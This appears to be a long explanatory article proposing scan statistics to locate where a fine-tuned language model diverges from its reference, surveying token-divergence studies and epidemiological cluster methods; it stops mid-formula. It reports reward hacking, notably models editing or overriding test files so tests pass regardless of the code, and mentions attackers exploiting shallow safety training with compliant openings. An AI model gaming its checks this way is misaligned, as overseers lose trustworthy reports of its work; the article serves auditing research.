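# Locating where a fine-tuned language model departs from its reference with scan statistics and multiple-testing corrections

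## What does it mean for a fine-tuned model to diverge, and why ask where?

A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then fine-tune it, which means training it further for a purpose such as answering questions or writing code. Anyone with access to both the original and the fine-tuned model can run them on the same text and measure how far their predictions differ, word by word and prompt by prompt. Localization means finding where they differ most and deciding which of those differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

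Epidemiologists face a similar problem with maps of disease cases. They often use a scan statistic, which is the highest score among many candidate regions, and compare it with the highest score that chance would give. The same method might show at which words and on which kinds of prompt fine-tuning changed a model. This matters mostly for safety. Training by reward sometimes teaches a model to collect the reward without doing the task, but it also changes harmless things such as layout, and both changes show up as divergence.

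### Policies and reference models

Language models read and write in tokens, such as words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and special markers that users rarely see. To write a response, the model computes probabilities for the next token, a sampling routine draws one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The prefix is everything before the position being examined, including the prompt. In a chat system, the prefix also contains a template, which is the fixed text and special tokens that wrap a prompt or mark the parts of a conversation. Every later prediction depends on the template too, so changing it can shift a model's output without any training.

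Researchers call a model a policy when they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token. The reference model is the fixed model they compare it with, usually the one fine-tuning started from.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate given answers. Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this stage teaches formatting. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and an automatic check rewards the ones that pass. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes RLVR as the older method of learning from human feedback, but with a verification function instead of a reward model trained on human preferences. This function might compare the answer with a known one or run unit tests on code. Developers often add a penalty to keep the model from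 drifting too far from the reference model, so the training code may already compute the divergence.

### An invented example

Suppose a company trains a coding model by RLVR. Each task includes an unfinished program and a file of tests, and the model can edit both. It earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. After training, the model differs from its reference in two ways. It starts its answers with a different label on the code fence, the line of backticks that opens a code block. On some hard tasks, it also edits the test file so that the tests pass whatever the program does. The new label is a formatting artifact because it doesn't change the substance of the answer. Editing the tests is reward exploitation, also called reward hacking, because it raises the proxy reward (the score used in training) without serving the goal that the score stands for.

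Real models behave similarly. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists passing unit tests as a common proxy for working code and reports that models increasingly cheat on tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding models tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, so models could pass only by taking a shortcut. On the harder of these tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by modifying the tests, despite explicit instructions not to.

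The nearest counterpart is the small training environment in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), built around an arithmetic puzzle with a solution file and a test file. The puzzle is simple enough that the researchers could compute both the true reward (whether the expression is correct) and the proxy (whether the tests pass). The training reward combined the test result with a basic reward for formatting, so a change of layout and a habit of cheating can grow under the same training signal, as in the invented example.

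Where the cheating happened depended on how the model had learned it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was first trained with SFT on sample answers, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. After RLVR, it cheated on 96% of problems when it always took its most probable token, almost always by overriding the check in the test file. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had no such SFT. It cheated on 61% of problems, leaving the test file alone and instead changing the target number in the solution file to one it could reach. Knowing only that each model had changed would not reveal this difference.

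The case also shows that the choice of reference matters. Comparing the final 7B model with its SFT version measures only what reinforcement learning added, while comparing it with the original model also captures any effects of the cheating examples.

### Divergence at one position

Take a prompt $x$ and the response tokens so far, $y_{<t}$. Together they form the prefix. Write $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model. For a possible next token $v$, the log ratio is

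$$\ell_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

It is positive where the policy favors the token more than the reference does, and negative where it favors it less. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, as Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, define it, is the expected log ratio when the policy does the drawing:

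$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \sum_v \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, \ell_t(v).$$

$\mathrm{KL}_t$ is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Individual log ratios can be negative, but their average $\mathrm{KL}_t$ cannot, and it is zero only when the two distributions give every token the same probability.

In the coding example, suppose the reference gives the old fence a probability of 0.9 and the new one 0.1, and the policy reverses these probabilities. The log ratio is then about 2.20 for the new fence and −2.20 for the old, and the KL divergence is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20, or 1.76 nats. Suppose also that, where the model names the file it will write to next, the reference gives the test file a probability of 0.001 and the policy gives it 0.05, with the rest going to the program file in both cases. The policy is fifty times as likely to name the test file, yet the divergence there is only about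 0.15 nats. The harmless change produces roughly twelve times as much divergence as the harmful one, so the height of a peak is a poor guide to its importance.

KL divergence is also asymmetric: exchanging the two models generally changes the value. And it becomes infinite if the reference gives zero probability to a token that the policy might write. For these reasons the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, in *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a token-level study of RLVR, preferred the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. It starts from the average of the two distributions, $M_t = \tfrac{1}{2}(\pi + \pi_{\text{ref}})$, and takes the mean of their KL divergences from it:

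$$\mathrm{JS}_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, M_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, M_t).$$

JS divergence is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, so a few extreme positions cannot dominate an average. It also stays finite when researchers keep only the most probable tokens at each position, as they often must when memory is limited. In the example, it is about 0.37 nats for the fence and 0.016 for the file name, so the edit looks even smaller relative to the fence than it does under the other measure. "Token divergence" refers to either measure.

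### From one token to a whole response

A model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each given its prefix. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the log ratio of the response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. Next, average over responses that the policy writes. As the short proof in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) shows, the term for position $t$ depends only on the tokens up to $t$. Everything later drops out, and the average over the token at $t$ is the KL divergence at that position. The result is the chain rule:

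$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}_t\Big].$$

The divergence between the two models over whole responses is the expected sum of their divergences at each token. Because responses vary in length, the decision to stop must count as a token, a condition that *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) states explicitly.

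A response's total divergence doesn't show how that divergence is spread across its tokens. Suppose one 1,000-token response has a divergence of 0.01 nats at every token, and another of the same length has 2 nats at five tokens and zero everywhere else. Both total 10 nats and average 0.01 nats per token. At 0.01 nats, the policy gives its own choices about 1% more probability than the reference does, as a geometric average. At 2 nats, it gives them about seven times as much. The first pattern could be a slight shift of tone throughout, while the second is a handful of decisions, and someone who wants to know what training did would read those five places first.

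The chain rule holds for KL divergence but not for JS divergence, so per-token JS values don't add up to the JS divergence of whole responses. A thousand tokens at 0.01 nats each sum to 10 nats, but the JS divergence of whole responses can never exceed 0.69 nats. A map of per-token JS divergence can therefore show where the models differ, but not how much each location contributes to the total.

The other caution is that the comparison depends on which model writes the prefixes. The chain rule requires responses from the policy, which *Sparse but Critical* used. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026), which audits fine-tuned models for planted content, instead let the original model continue each prompt for up to 64 tokens and compared the two models along that text. Both comparisons are fair, but they test the models on different prefixes. If the coding model edits tests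 only after reasoning that the reference would almost never write, prefixes from the reference may never reach the point where the edits happen.

The chain rule can also split the total divergence according to what responses do. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* uses it to separate the divergence between actions from the average divergence between wordings of the same action. If the two actions are "edits the tests" and "leaves them alone", the new fence adds only to the wording part. But someone has to name the actions beforehand, and an auditor often does not know what to look for.

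### Testing whether, and testing where

A statistical test is used to decide whether to reject a null hypothesis, a statement about chance or ordinary variation. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

Most current tests on pairs of models check whether they differ at all. For example, providers can change the model behind an endpoint, the address at which they serve it, without notice, and customers want to know when this happens. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, send an endpoint the same set of prompts every few hours, 800 short requests in all, and turn the responses into vectors. For each prompt they compute a distance between the old vectors and the new ones, and add up the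 distances over all prompts. Their null hypothesis is that the old and new vectors come from the same distribution. To test it, they pool the vectors for each prompt, split them at random into two groups, recompute the total, and repeat. If 3 of 1,000 random splits give a total at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.003.

In trials, the method detected a new model version, or the same model at lower numerical precision, at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a small change in the randomness of sampling. The method computes a distance for each prompt but keeps only the sum, so the customer learns that something changed, and when, but not on which prompts.

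This kind of test reveals little about a fine-tuned model, because we already know that training changed it. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) tested the null hypothesis that a model had not changed, using only the first word or token of its answers, and could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. Their detector scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That sensitivity is useful to a customer who worries that a model has been swapped without notice, but the company in the example would get an alarm after every training run, whether or not the model had learned to cheat.

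A test of where a model diverges needs a different null hypothesis, that the divergence in a given region (a run of tokens or a set of prompts) is no larger than ordinary fine-tuning would produce there. Sun and colleagues come closest to such a test for sets of prompts. They averaged the JS divergence over each of 141 tasks and ranked the tasks. In 73 of 108 models with planted content, the affected task was among the top three, but it came first in only 12. Two other tasks repeatedly outranked it, one that was in every model's harmless training data and one that was in no training data but still ranked high in clean models. The ranking returns three tasks even for clean models and involves no test against chance, so Sun and colleagues decide whether a model is clean in a second stage, which searches the responses for repeated content.

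Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, do test whether the differences they find could be due to chance. They group related prompts, have a language model describe how the two models might differ on each group, and check every description on held-out prompts. They also limit the expected share of false findings among those they report. But they fix the groups in advance and compare written text, whereas a scan would measure divergence and search over many possible regions.

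As of December 2026, no published study appears to run a disease-cluster scan over the divergence between a fine-tuned policy and its reference. Some papers use related methods. *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023) scans a single language model's internal activations, comparing them with its activations on reference data rather than with a second model. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses scan-type tests to estimate how much of a text carries a watermark, a hidden statistical mark of machine origin.

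*Efficient Regression Models for Scan Statistics* (2026) describes the scan framework as a way to detect localized departures from an assumed background model. For a fine-tuned model, the background must be the divergence that harmless fine-tuning produces at each location. The reference model alone can't serve as the background, because a fine-tuned policy can depart from it in many harmless places.

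The evidence therefore comes from separate fields. Machine-learning researchers have measured token divergences, audited models for poisoned training data and trained models that cheat in known ways. Epidemiologists and statisticians developed scan statistics and multiple-testing corrections, largely on data such as disease counts, where neighboring points depend on one another differently than the tokens of a response do. It is still an inference that these methods work on token divergences, and nobody seems to have measured how often such a scan would raise a false alarm.

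## Where do fine-tuned models differ from the models they started from?

The clearest measurements come from models trained on math problems. After RLVR, their predictions stay almost the same at most tokens of a response and change sharply at a few. SFT spreads the changes across more tokens, and training for safety or factual accuracy produces different patterns. Researchers know much less about where reward exploitation appears.

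### Most tokens barely change under RLVR

*Sparse but Critical* (ICLR 2026), the most detailed account, compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two RLVR versions of it, one trained with the SimpleRL recipe and the other with DAPO. Both recipes sample several answers to each problem, raise the probability of those that score above the group's average, and limit how far one update can push a token's probability. DAPO loosens the upper limit and drops the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model.

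The test problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American high-school math competition. The fine-tuned model wrote 32 responses to each problem, and the team ran both models on that text and computed the JS divergence between their predictions at every token. On AIME 2024, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. It was also near zero at most positions on graduate-level science questions and in other Qwen and Mistral models.

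The gap between 83% and 98% is hard to interpret because the two recipes differ in their training data as well as their limits. The team therefore trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice with DAPO on the same data, changing only the upper limit. The run with the tighter limit changed fewer positions, but its largest changes were larger.

Truncating the models' distributions before comparing them can hide rare behavior. For most of its results, the team kept only the most probable tokens at each position, up to a combined probability of about 0.7, because the models drew their answers from that set. In the coding example, both models give the program file a probability of at least 0.95, so truncation would remove the test file from both distributions and reduce the divergence there from 0.016 nats to zero. An auditor could then miss the shift that the company needs to find. At the code fence,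 each model would keep only its preferred label, and the divergence would rise from 0.37 nats to the maximum of 0.69. Truncation doesn't explain the sparsity, since the team still found almost no change at most positions when it repeated the measurement with estimates of the full distributions.

The team also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B by SFT on 42,000 samples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. Divergence was higher across the whole response than with RLVR, and many more positions changed strongly. The data may explain this as much as the method does, since the SFT model was learning to write like another developer's model, whereas RLVR trains a model on its own answers. Either way, an auditor shouldn't judge an SFT model against the background divergence of an RLVR model.

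### Where the changes fall

On average, divergence in the RLVR models is highest near the start of a response, falls through the middle and rises slightly toward the end. The team links the early peak to initial choices about how to approach the problem, and the late rise to answer formatting and the decision to stop. Divergence within individual responses is much less smooth than the average, with isolated peaks almost anywhere.

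Uncertainty is a better guide than position. The usual measure is entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens:

$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Entropy was mostly low where the two models agreed. SimpleRL's strong changes were mainly where the base model had been uncertain. DAPO also overturned some of the base model's confident predictions.

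Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, found the same link between entropy and change in text that the base model wrote. In four pairs of models, the fine-tuned model preferred a different token at 1% to 4% of positions, where the base model's entropy was roughly 8 to 13 times its level elsewhere. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, reports a rank correlation of 0.95 between a token's entropy and the change in its log probability, again on math text. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about half of the total change.

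Part of that correlation is arithmetic. A token with a probability of 0.99 can hardly gain any more, so its log probability can change much only by falling. Still, the correlation is strong enough to mislead an auditor, because ordinary training will produce more divergence wherever the reference model was unsure.

The word at a given position is not a reliable sign of whether the two models differ there. In *Sparse but Critical*, numerals and operators were common at stable positions, while function words and reasoning terms were common at changed ones. However, "the" was among the most frequent words at high-divergence positions even though most of its occurrences had very low divergence. Checking each occurrence in context is therefore better than relying on a list of suspicious words.

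RLVR also doesn't usually introduce tokens that the base model would almost never have written. At positions with a JS divergence above 0.1, the fine-tuned model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. Under DAPO, only about 5% of these tokens had a base probability below 0.01. In the coding example, the test file has a probability of 0.001 under the reference, so if it became the policy's most likely choice, that would be one of these unusual changes.

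### Swapping tokens to test for cause

A large divergence doesn't prove that a position matters to the outcome. To test this, the team used cross-sampling, in which two models take turns writing one response. In the forward direction, the base model writes by default and the RLVR model supplies tokens only where they disagree strongly:

1. Both models process the current prefix and compute their next-token distributions.
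2. If the JS divergence exceeds a fixed threshold, the next token comes from the RLVR model. Otherwise it comes from the base model.
3. The token joins the prefix, and the process repeats.
4. After a set number of interventions, the base model finishes the response alone.

By raising that number, the team could see how accuracy grew with each further intervention. The reverse direction exchanges the roles, so that the RLVR model writes by default and the base model supplies the tokens at points of disagreement. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B:

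| Problems | Recipe | Direction | Tokens changed per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Forward | 38 | 3.86% | 8.2% to over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 29 | 5% | 25.5% to below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Forward | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% to over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Reverse | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% to below 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Forward | 13 | 1.53% | 5.3% to over 14% |
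| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 31 | 4.73% | 12.7% to below 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Forward | 230 | 6.47% | 5% to over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Reverse | 181 | 9.89% | 32% to below 4.5% |

The counts leave out interventions that did not change the token. In the first row, the RLVR model supplied 75 tokens per response, but about half matched what the base model would have written.

The forward results show that the RLVR model's choices at these positions are enough to produce its accuracy, even when the base model writes everything else, and the reverse results show that its accuracy depends on those choices. Accuracy changed gradually as interventions accumulated, so no single token accounts for the gain.

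Some of this follows from the design. Wherever the models disagree strongly, the forward procedure uses the RLVR model, so the mixed text must resemble that model's own. The team proves a version of this for a threshold on KL divergence with no cap on interventions. Write $P_{\text{mix}}$ for the mixed distribution over whole responses, $P_{\text{RL}}$ for the RLVR model's, $\varepsilon$ for the threshold and $N_0$ for the number of tokens left to the base model. Then

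$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{mix}} \,\|\, P_{\text{RL}}) \le \varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}[N_0].$$

This follows from the chain rule. Tokens from the RLVR model add nothing to the sum, and each of the others adds at most $\varepsilon$. A low enough threshold nearly guarantees recovering the accuracy, so the main finding is how few tokens it takes. That number also depends on the threshold, which the team set between 0.002 and 0.1 for different models and problems.

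The problem is starker in one experiment by Akgül and colleagues, who always took the most probable token and replaced the base model's choice wherever the fine-tuned model preferred another. Accuracy necessarily matched the fine-tuned model's exactly, because this procedure reproduces that model's output almost token for token.

As a control, Akgül and colleagues inserted random alternatives from the base model's top 20 tokens at the same positions. Accuracy was no better than the base model's and often worse, so the choice of token matters as well as the position. They also tried using the fine-tuned model's token only where the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2, whether or not the two models disagreed there. This matched the fine-tuned model's accuracy for one pair of models and came close for another. In *Sparse but Critical*, swapping in RLVR tokens at random positions, as a control,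 improved accuracy much more slowly than swapping them in at divergent positions.

The reverse experiments are harder to interpret. With SimpleRL on AIME 2025, accuracy fell below 4%, lower than the base model's 5.3%, so losing the gains from training can't fully explain the drop. Switching between the two models may itself lower accuracy, perhaps by leading the RLVR model into text it would rarely have produced.

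Cross-sampling also doesn't show which of the swapped tokens mattered, and many of the swaps looked interchangeable to a human reader. A later training experiment in the same paper doesn't identify them either. Giving extra weight to the tokens that were changing most during training raised average accuracy on three sets of math problems from 42.5% to 45.1%, but giving extra weight to the tokens that were changing least raised it to 44.9%.

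### What the borrowed tokens look like

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) sampled from Qwen3-4B-Base except where its most probable token differed from that of its RLVR version. At those positions, about 4% of the total, they used the RLVR model's token. On 120 AIME problems, this raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the RLVR model. The substitutions recovered 90.5% of the RLVR model's gain, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 109%.

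They then classified 9,099 replacements in 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About 75% were ordinary changes of wording, 11.8% changed formatting and 2.2% changed numbers. Openings and pauses such as "Wait" made up about 2%. Most of the replacements would therefore look unremarkable to an auditor, even though together they turned failure into success.

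A replacement can also affect text much later in the response. The mixed responses averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248, although the base model wrote about 96% of their tokens. Each replacement token became part of the prefix and could change everything after it. A scan for divergence would find the positions where the models differ, but the changed behavior might appear hundreds of tokens later, in text that both models would write given the same prefix.

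The RLVR model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the word into the base model's text by a fixed rule, without the RLVR model's timing, accuracy fell to 4.5%. Like "the", "Wait" can be important in one place and useless or harmful in another.

### The first few tokens

In early work described in *ShallowDefend* (2026), Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that safety-trained models differed from their base models almost only in the first few tokens of a response. Attackers could exploit this by supplying a compliant opening, which the model tended to continue.

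*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation for why safety training mostly affects the opening of a response. The base model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, so training has little to correct at later tokens.

More recent safety training doesn't always produce this pattern. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to reason about safety before it answers, and reports the average KL divergence at each token position. The divergence stayed high well beyond the opening on safety prompts but stayed very low on general prompts. Developers would hope for this combination, which can only be seen by testing both kinds of prompt.

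In the *ShallowDefend* experiment, where the trained model diverged depended on the choice of reference. The model assesses a conversation before deciding how to respond. Compared with an unaligned version, it diverged throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision token, and hardly at all afterward. Compared with the base model, both versions diverged sharply starting at the first token, because the base model begins answering immediately. This early divergence mostly reflects a change in the form of the response, and using a reference that shares that form removes much of it.

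The first words of a response matter in mathematics too. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, all 1,920 mixed responses began with "Alright", the RLVR model's usual first word. Forcing the base model to start with that word alone raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from training. This estimate is rough because the base model's own accuracy varied from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs, and forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%. The later replacements added another 5.2 percentage points. In a different setup, *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that giving the base model the first 20 tokens of an RLVR model's reasoning brought it close to the trained model's accuracy.

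The word "Alright" seems to change how many problems the model solves, though an auditor would probably dismiss it as a matter of style. High divergence at an opening isn't necessarily superficial, but it is common enough that it should be compared with the divergence at other openings. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) makes a simple comparison of this kind. For each common token, it splits the average divergence into the amount typical of the positions where the token occurs and a remainder specific to the token.

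### Factual claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) first predicted where their training would have its effect, whereas researchers in earlier work measured first and interpreted the locations afterward. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct or withdraw its own false claims. The reward came largely from probes, small classifiers that read the model's activations, the vectors it computes as it processes each token. With no corrections inserted into its text, the trained model made about 10% fewer unsupported claims than the original.

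If the training worked as intended, the two models should differ more on false claims than on true ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the factual claims from each response and checked them by web search. The researchers averaged the KL divergence separately over the tokens of supported and unsupported claims. In text by the original model, the averages were 0.0127 nats for supported claims and 0.0166 for unsupported ones. In text by the trained model, they were 0.0151 and 0.0187.

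By these averages, the divergence was 31% and 24% higher on unsupported claims, although the paper's main text gives the difference as 10% to 20%. The difference is also small compared with the variation between responses, which had standard deviations of 0.007 to 0.012 nats. The average difference may be reliable over many responses, but the divergence on a single claim would be weak evidence of whether that claim was true.

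Uncertainty could explain some of the result. A model's next-token predictions are probably more uncertain when it invents a date than when it recalls one, and in the math experiments RLVR changed predictions most where they were uncertain. Showing that the training targeted falsehood would require comparing supported and unsupported claims on which the original model was equally uncertain.

### Traces on unrelated text

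Fine-tuning can also leave marks on a model's activations for text unrelated to the trained behavior. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models that had each been trained to have a known peculiarity. Some had learned false facts about baking, and others gave risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, subtracted one set of activations from the other at each of the first five tokens, and averaged the differences.

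These averages showed what the training had been about. When the researchers converted them into words, the averages from a model trained on false baking facts gave "culinary", and those from a model trained to give financial advice gave "stocks". When the researchers added the averages back into the model as it wrote, it produced text that resembled its training data.

The researchers then asked a language model to work out what each fine-tuned model had learned. With these clues and five chances to question the two models, it identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases. Without the clues, it did so in 39%, even with 50 chances.

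The likely cause is overfitting. Every training example shared a theme, so the model could improve its predictions by representing that theme all the time. When the researchers replaced that component of the activations with the original model's, predictions got worse on the training data. In two of the three models they tested this way, predictions on ordinary text got better.

The effect depends on narrow training. Broad training for chat left little or no trace, and adding one unrelated example for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably. Later token positions generally carried less information than the first few. Since much auditing research uses narrowly trained models, Minder and colleagues warn that methods tested on them may look better than they would on realistic models.

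A difference in activations is distinct from token divergence and may change the next-token probabilities very little. The finding still complicates localization, because if the same theme also raised token divergence at the start of unrelated texts, a scan could detect a real effect of the training where the trained behavior never occurs.

### Does reward exploitation come from a few large changes?

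When a model trained by RLVR writes that it should remove the assertions from a failing test, it might differ slightly from the base model at every token, or enormously at one or two. A forum user who raised this question suspected the second, with particular contexts triggering the decision to cheat. If so, a single direction in the model's activations might mark that decision.

The two patterns could make cheating equally likely, because log ratios add up over a sentence. A log ratio of 0.2 at each of 20 tokens makes the sentence about 55 times as likely as under the reference model, and so does a log ratio of 4 at a single token. A search for single peaks would find only the second pattern, while summing the log ratios over a run of tokens would find both.

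The mathematical evidence suggests that fine-tuning makes a few large changes, but it comes from training that made models more accurate. A model that learns to cheat on problems may not change in the same way.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) tracked models that learned to flatter users, write at excessive length or game coding tasks. In each case, exploitation appeared in a growing share of responses rather than as a slight shift in all of them, reaching 26% for flattery, 40% for length and 42% for coding. This suggests that some responses change a great deal while others don't, but it doesn't show how the change is spread over the tokens of an affected response.

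Studies of activations give mixed evidence for the idea of a single direction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports a direction that separates the tokens where a model reasons about cheating from its other reasoning. *Breaking Bad* (2026) identifies a direction linked to a task going badly. On a task where the unmodified model cheated 97% of the time, subtracting that direction steadily reduced cheating. At moderate strengths, it did so by changing how long the model kept trying honest fixes. This looks more like a tendency to give up that acts at many points than a single switch.

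*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) provides more direct evidence against the idea. Its method found most of the tokens that a judge model had marked as part of an exploit, and it outperformed a linear probe, which should be enough if a single direction explained the whole difference. The method also flagged 14 responses that the official check had counted as honest, but ten of them contained reasoning about an exploit. In one, the reasoning settled on a trick, but the response ended before any code was submitted.

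Activations can show that a model is processing something related to cheating, but not how much training changed the probability of each token. To answer the forum user's question, researchers would have to measure how far a policy known to cheat diverges from the reference through the passage where it first turns to cheating. They should probably start measuring well before the cheating becomes visible, because once the prefix contains a plan to edit the tests, the reference model may be as likely as the policy to carry it out. The two would then hardly differ on the edit itself.

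## How does a scan statistic find a cluster and test it against chance?

Health departments want to know whether and where a disease is unusually common. Testing every place separately, or testing only the place that looks worst, produces too many false alarms. A scan statistic avoids this by comparing the highest score from the whole search with the highest scores that chance alone would produce in the same search.

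### How false clusters arise

*Breast Cancer Clusters in the Northeast United States* (Kulldorff, Feuer and colleagues, 1997) studied deaths in 245 counties, counting the District of Columbia as one. If the risk had been the same everywhere, 245 separate tests at the 5% level would still have marked about 12 counties as unusual. A much stricter threshold would remove most of these false alarms, but it would also miss many real clusters. Separate tests also ignore whether the unusual counties are next to each other. *Anomalous Spatial Cluster Detection* (Neill and Moore, 2005) points out that one zip code with a moderately high count may not be worth an alarm, while a group of adjacent ones probably is.

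*An up-to-date review of scan statistics* (Abolhassani and Prates, 2021) traces the problem back to a 1959 study of brain tumors that tested each city separately. In 1987, Openshaw and colleagues introduced the Geographical Analysis Machine, which drew circles of many sizes around the points of a grid and kept every circle with a significant excess of cases. Clusters no longer had to follow city borders, but the method still ran so many tests that it marked clusters on maps where the cases fell at random.

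Testing only the worst-looking place leads to preselection bias, because the test reuses the cases that suggested the hypothesis. The breast cancer study describes an investigation that Congress ordered of Long Island and two other northeastern counties, Schoharie in New York and Tolland in Connecticut. Those two had the highest death rates in 1983–1987 among northeastern counties with at least 30 cases. Over the next five years, Schoharie had 19.8% fewer deaths than expected and Tolland had 16.3% fewer. In that later period, the same rule would have picked two different counties, each with about 27% more deaths than expected, and neither excess was statistically significant.

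### From a sliding window to a map

Joseph Naus began the mathematical study of scan statistics in the 1960s. In the simplest case, the data are points on a line, such as the dates of hospital admissions over a year. A window of fixed length slides along the line, and the scan statistic is the largest number of points it ever contains. To test that cluster against chance, we calculate how often randomly placed points would produce a window at least that full anywhere on the line.

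Finding clusters on a disease map requires a more flexible method, because nobody knows the size of a cluster in advance and more cases occur where more people live. Martin Kulldorff and Neville Nagarwalla addressed both problems in *Spatial disease clusters* (1995) by scoring regions with a likelihood ratio, which puts large and small regions on one scale so that a single search can compare them. Kulldorff set out the general theory in 1997.

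The breast cancer study used a circular window centered on each county in turn. The radius grew from zero until the circle held half the population of the Northeast, and a county was included if its central point fell inside the circle. This produced a very large number of overlapping candidate clusters, from single counties to groups of states.

### Scoring a region

Let $C$ be the number of cases on the whole map, $c$ the number inside the window, and $E$ the number that the null hypothesis predicts there. The expected counts add up to $C$ over the whole map, so the null hypothesis predicts $C - E$ cases outside the window. Kulldorff's score for the window is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

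$$\mathrm{LLR} = c \ln\frac{c}{E} + (C - c)\ln\frac{C - c}{C - E} \quad \text{if } c > E, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The formula compares how well two hypotheses fit the same counts. The null hypothesis is that every place has the same risk. The alternative is that cases are $c/E$ times as common as expected inside the window and $(C-c)/(C-E)$ times as common outside it, the two rates that fit the data best. Both hypotheses assume the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. They also predict the same total, $C$, so most of the terms in their likelihoods cancel, leaving the two in the formula. The score is zero when $c$ is no larger than $E$ because the search is only for excesses.

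Suppose the company from the invented example sorts its coding prompts into ten groups of equal size. It flags every response whose divergence from the reference model exceeds a threshold that it fixed beforehand. There are 60 flagged responses, and 18 of them come from prompts about repairing failing tests. If flags were equally likely in all groups, each group would have 6, so

$$\mathrm{LLR} = 18 \ln\frac{18}{6} + 42 \ln\frac{42}{54} \approx 19.8 - 10.6 = 9.2.$$

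A score of 9.2 means the counts are $e^{9.2}$, or about 10,000, times as likely with two rates as with one. This ratio makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the company estimated both rates from the data and chose the group for its high count. To learn how unusual the score is, the company has to compare it with the scores that arise by chance.

The Poisson formula doesn't use the number of responses in each group. The Bernoulli version does, and the National Cancer Institute's *SaTScan* page, which describes a free program for such scans, recommends it for yes/no data such as sick and healthy people. Let $N$ be the number of responses in total and $n$ the number inside the window. As Kawashima, Yoneoka and colleagues (2025), in *New Insight of Spatial Scan Statistics via Regression Model*, write it out, the score has one term for the flagged responses and one for the unflagged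 ones, inside the window and outside it, minus the same two terms for the data as a whole:

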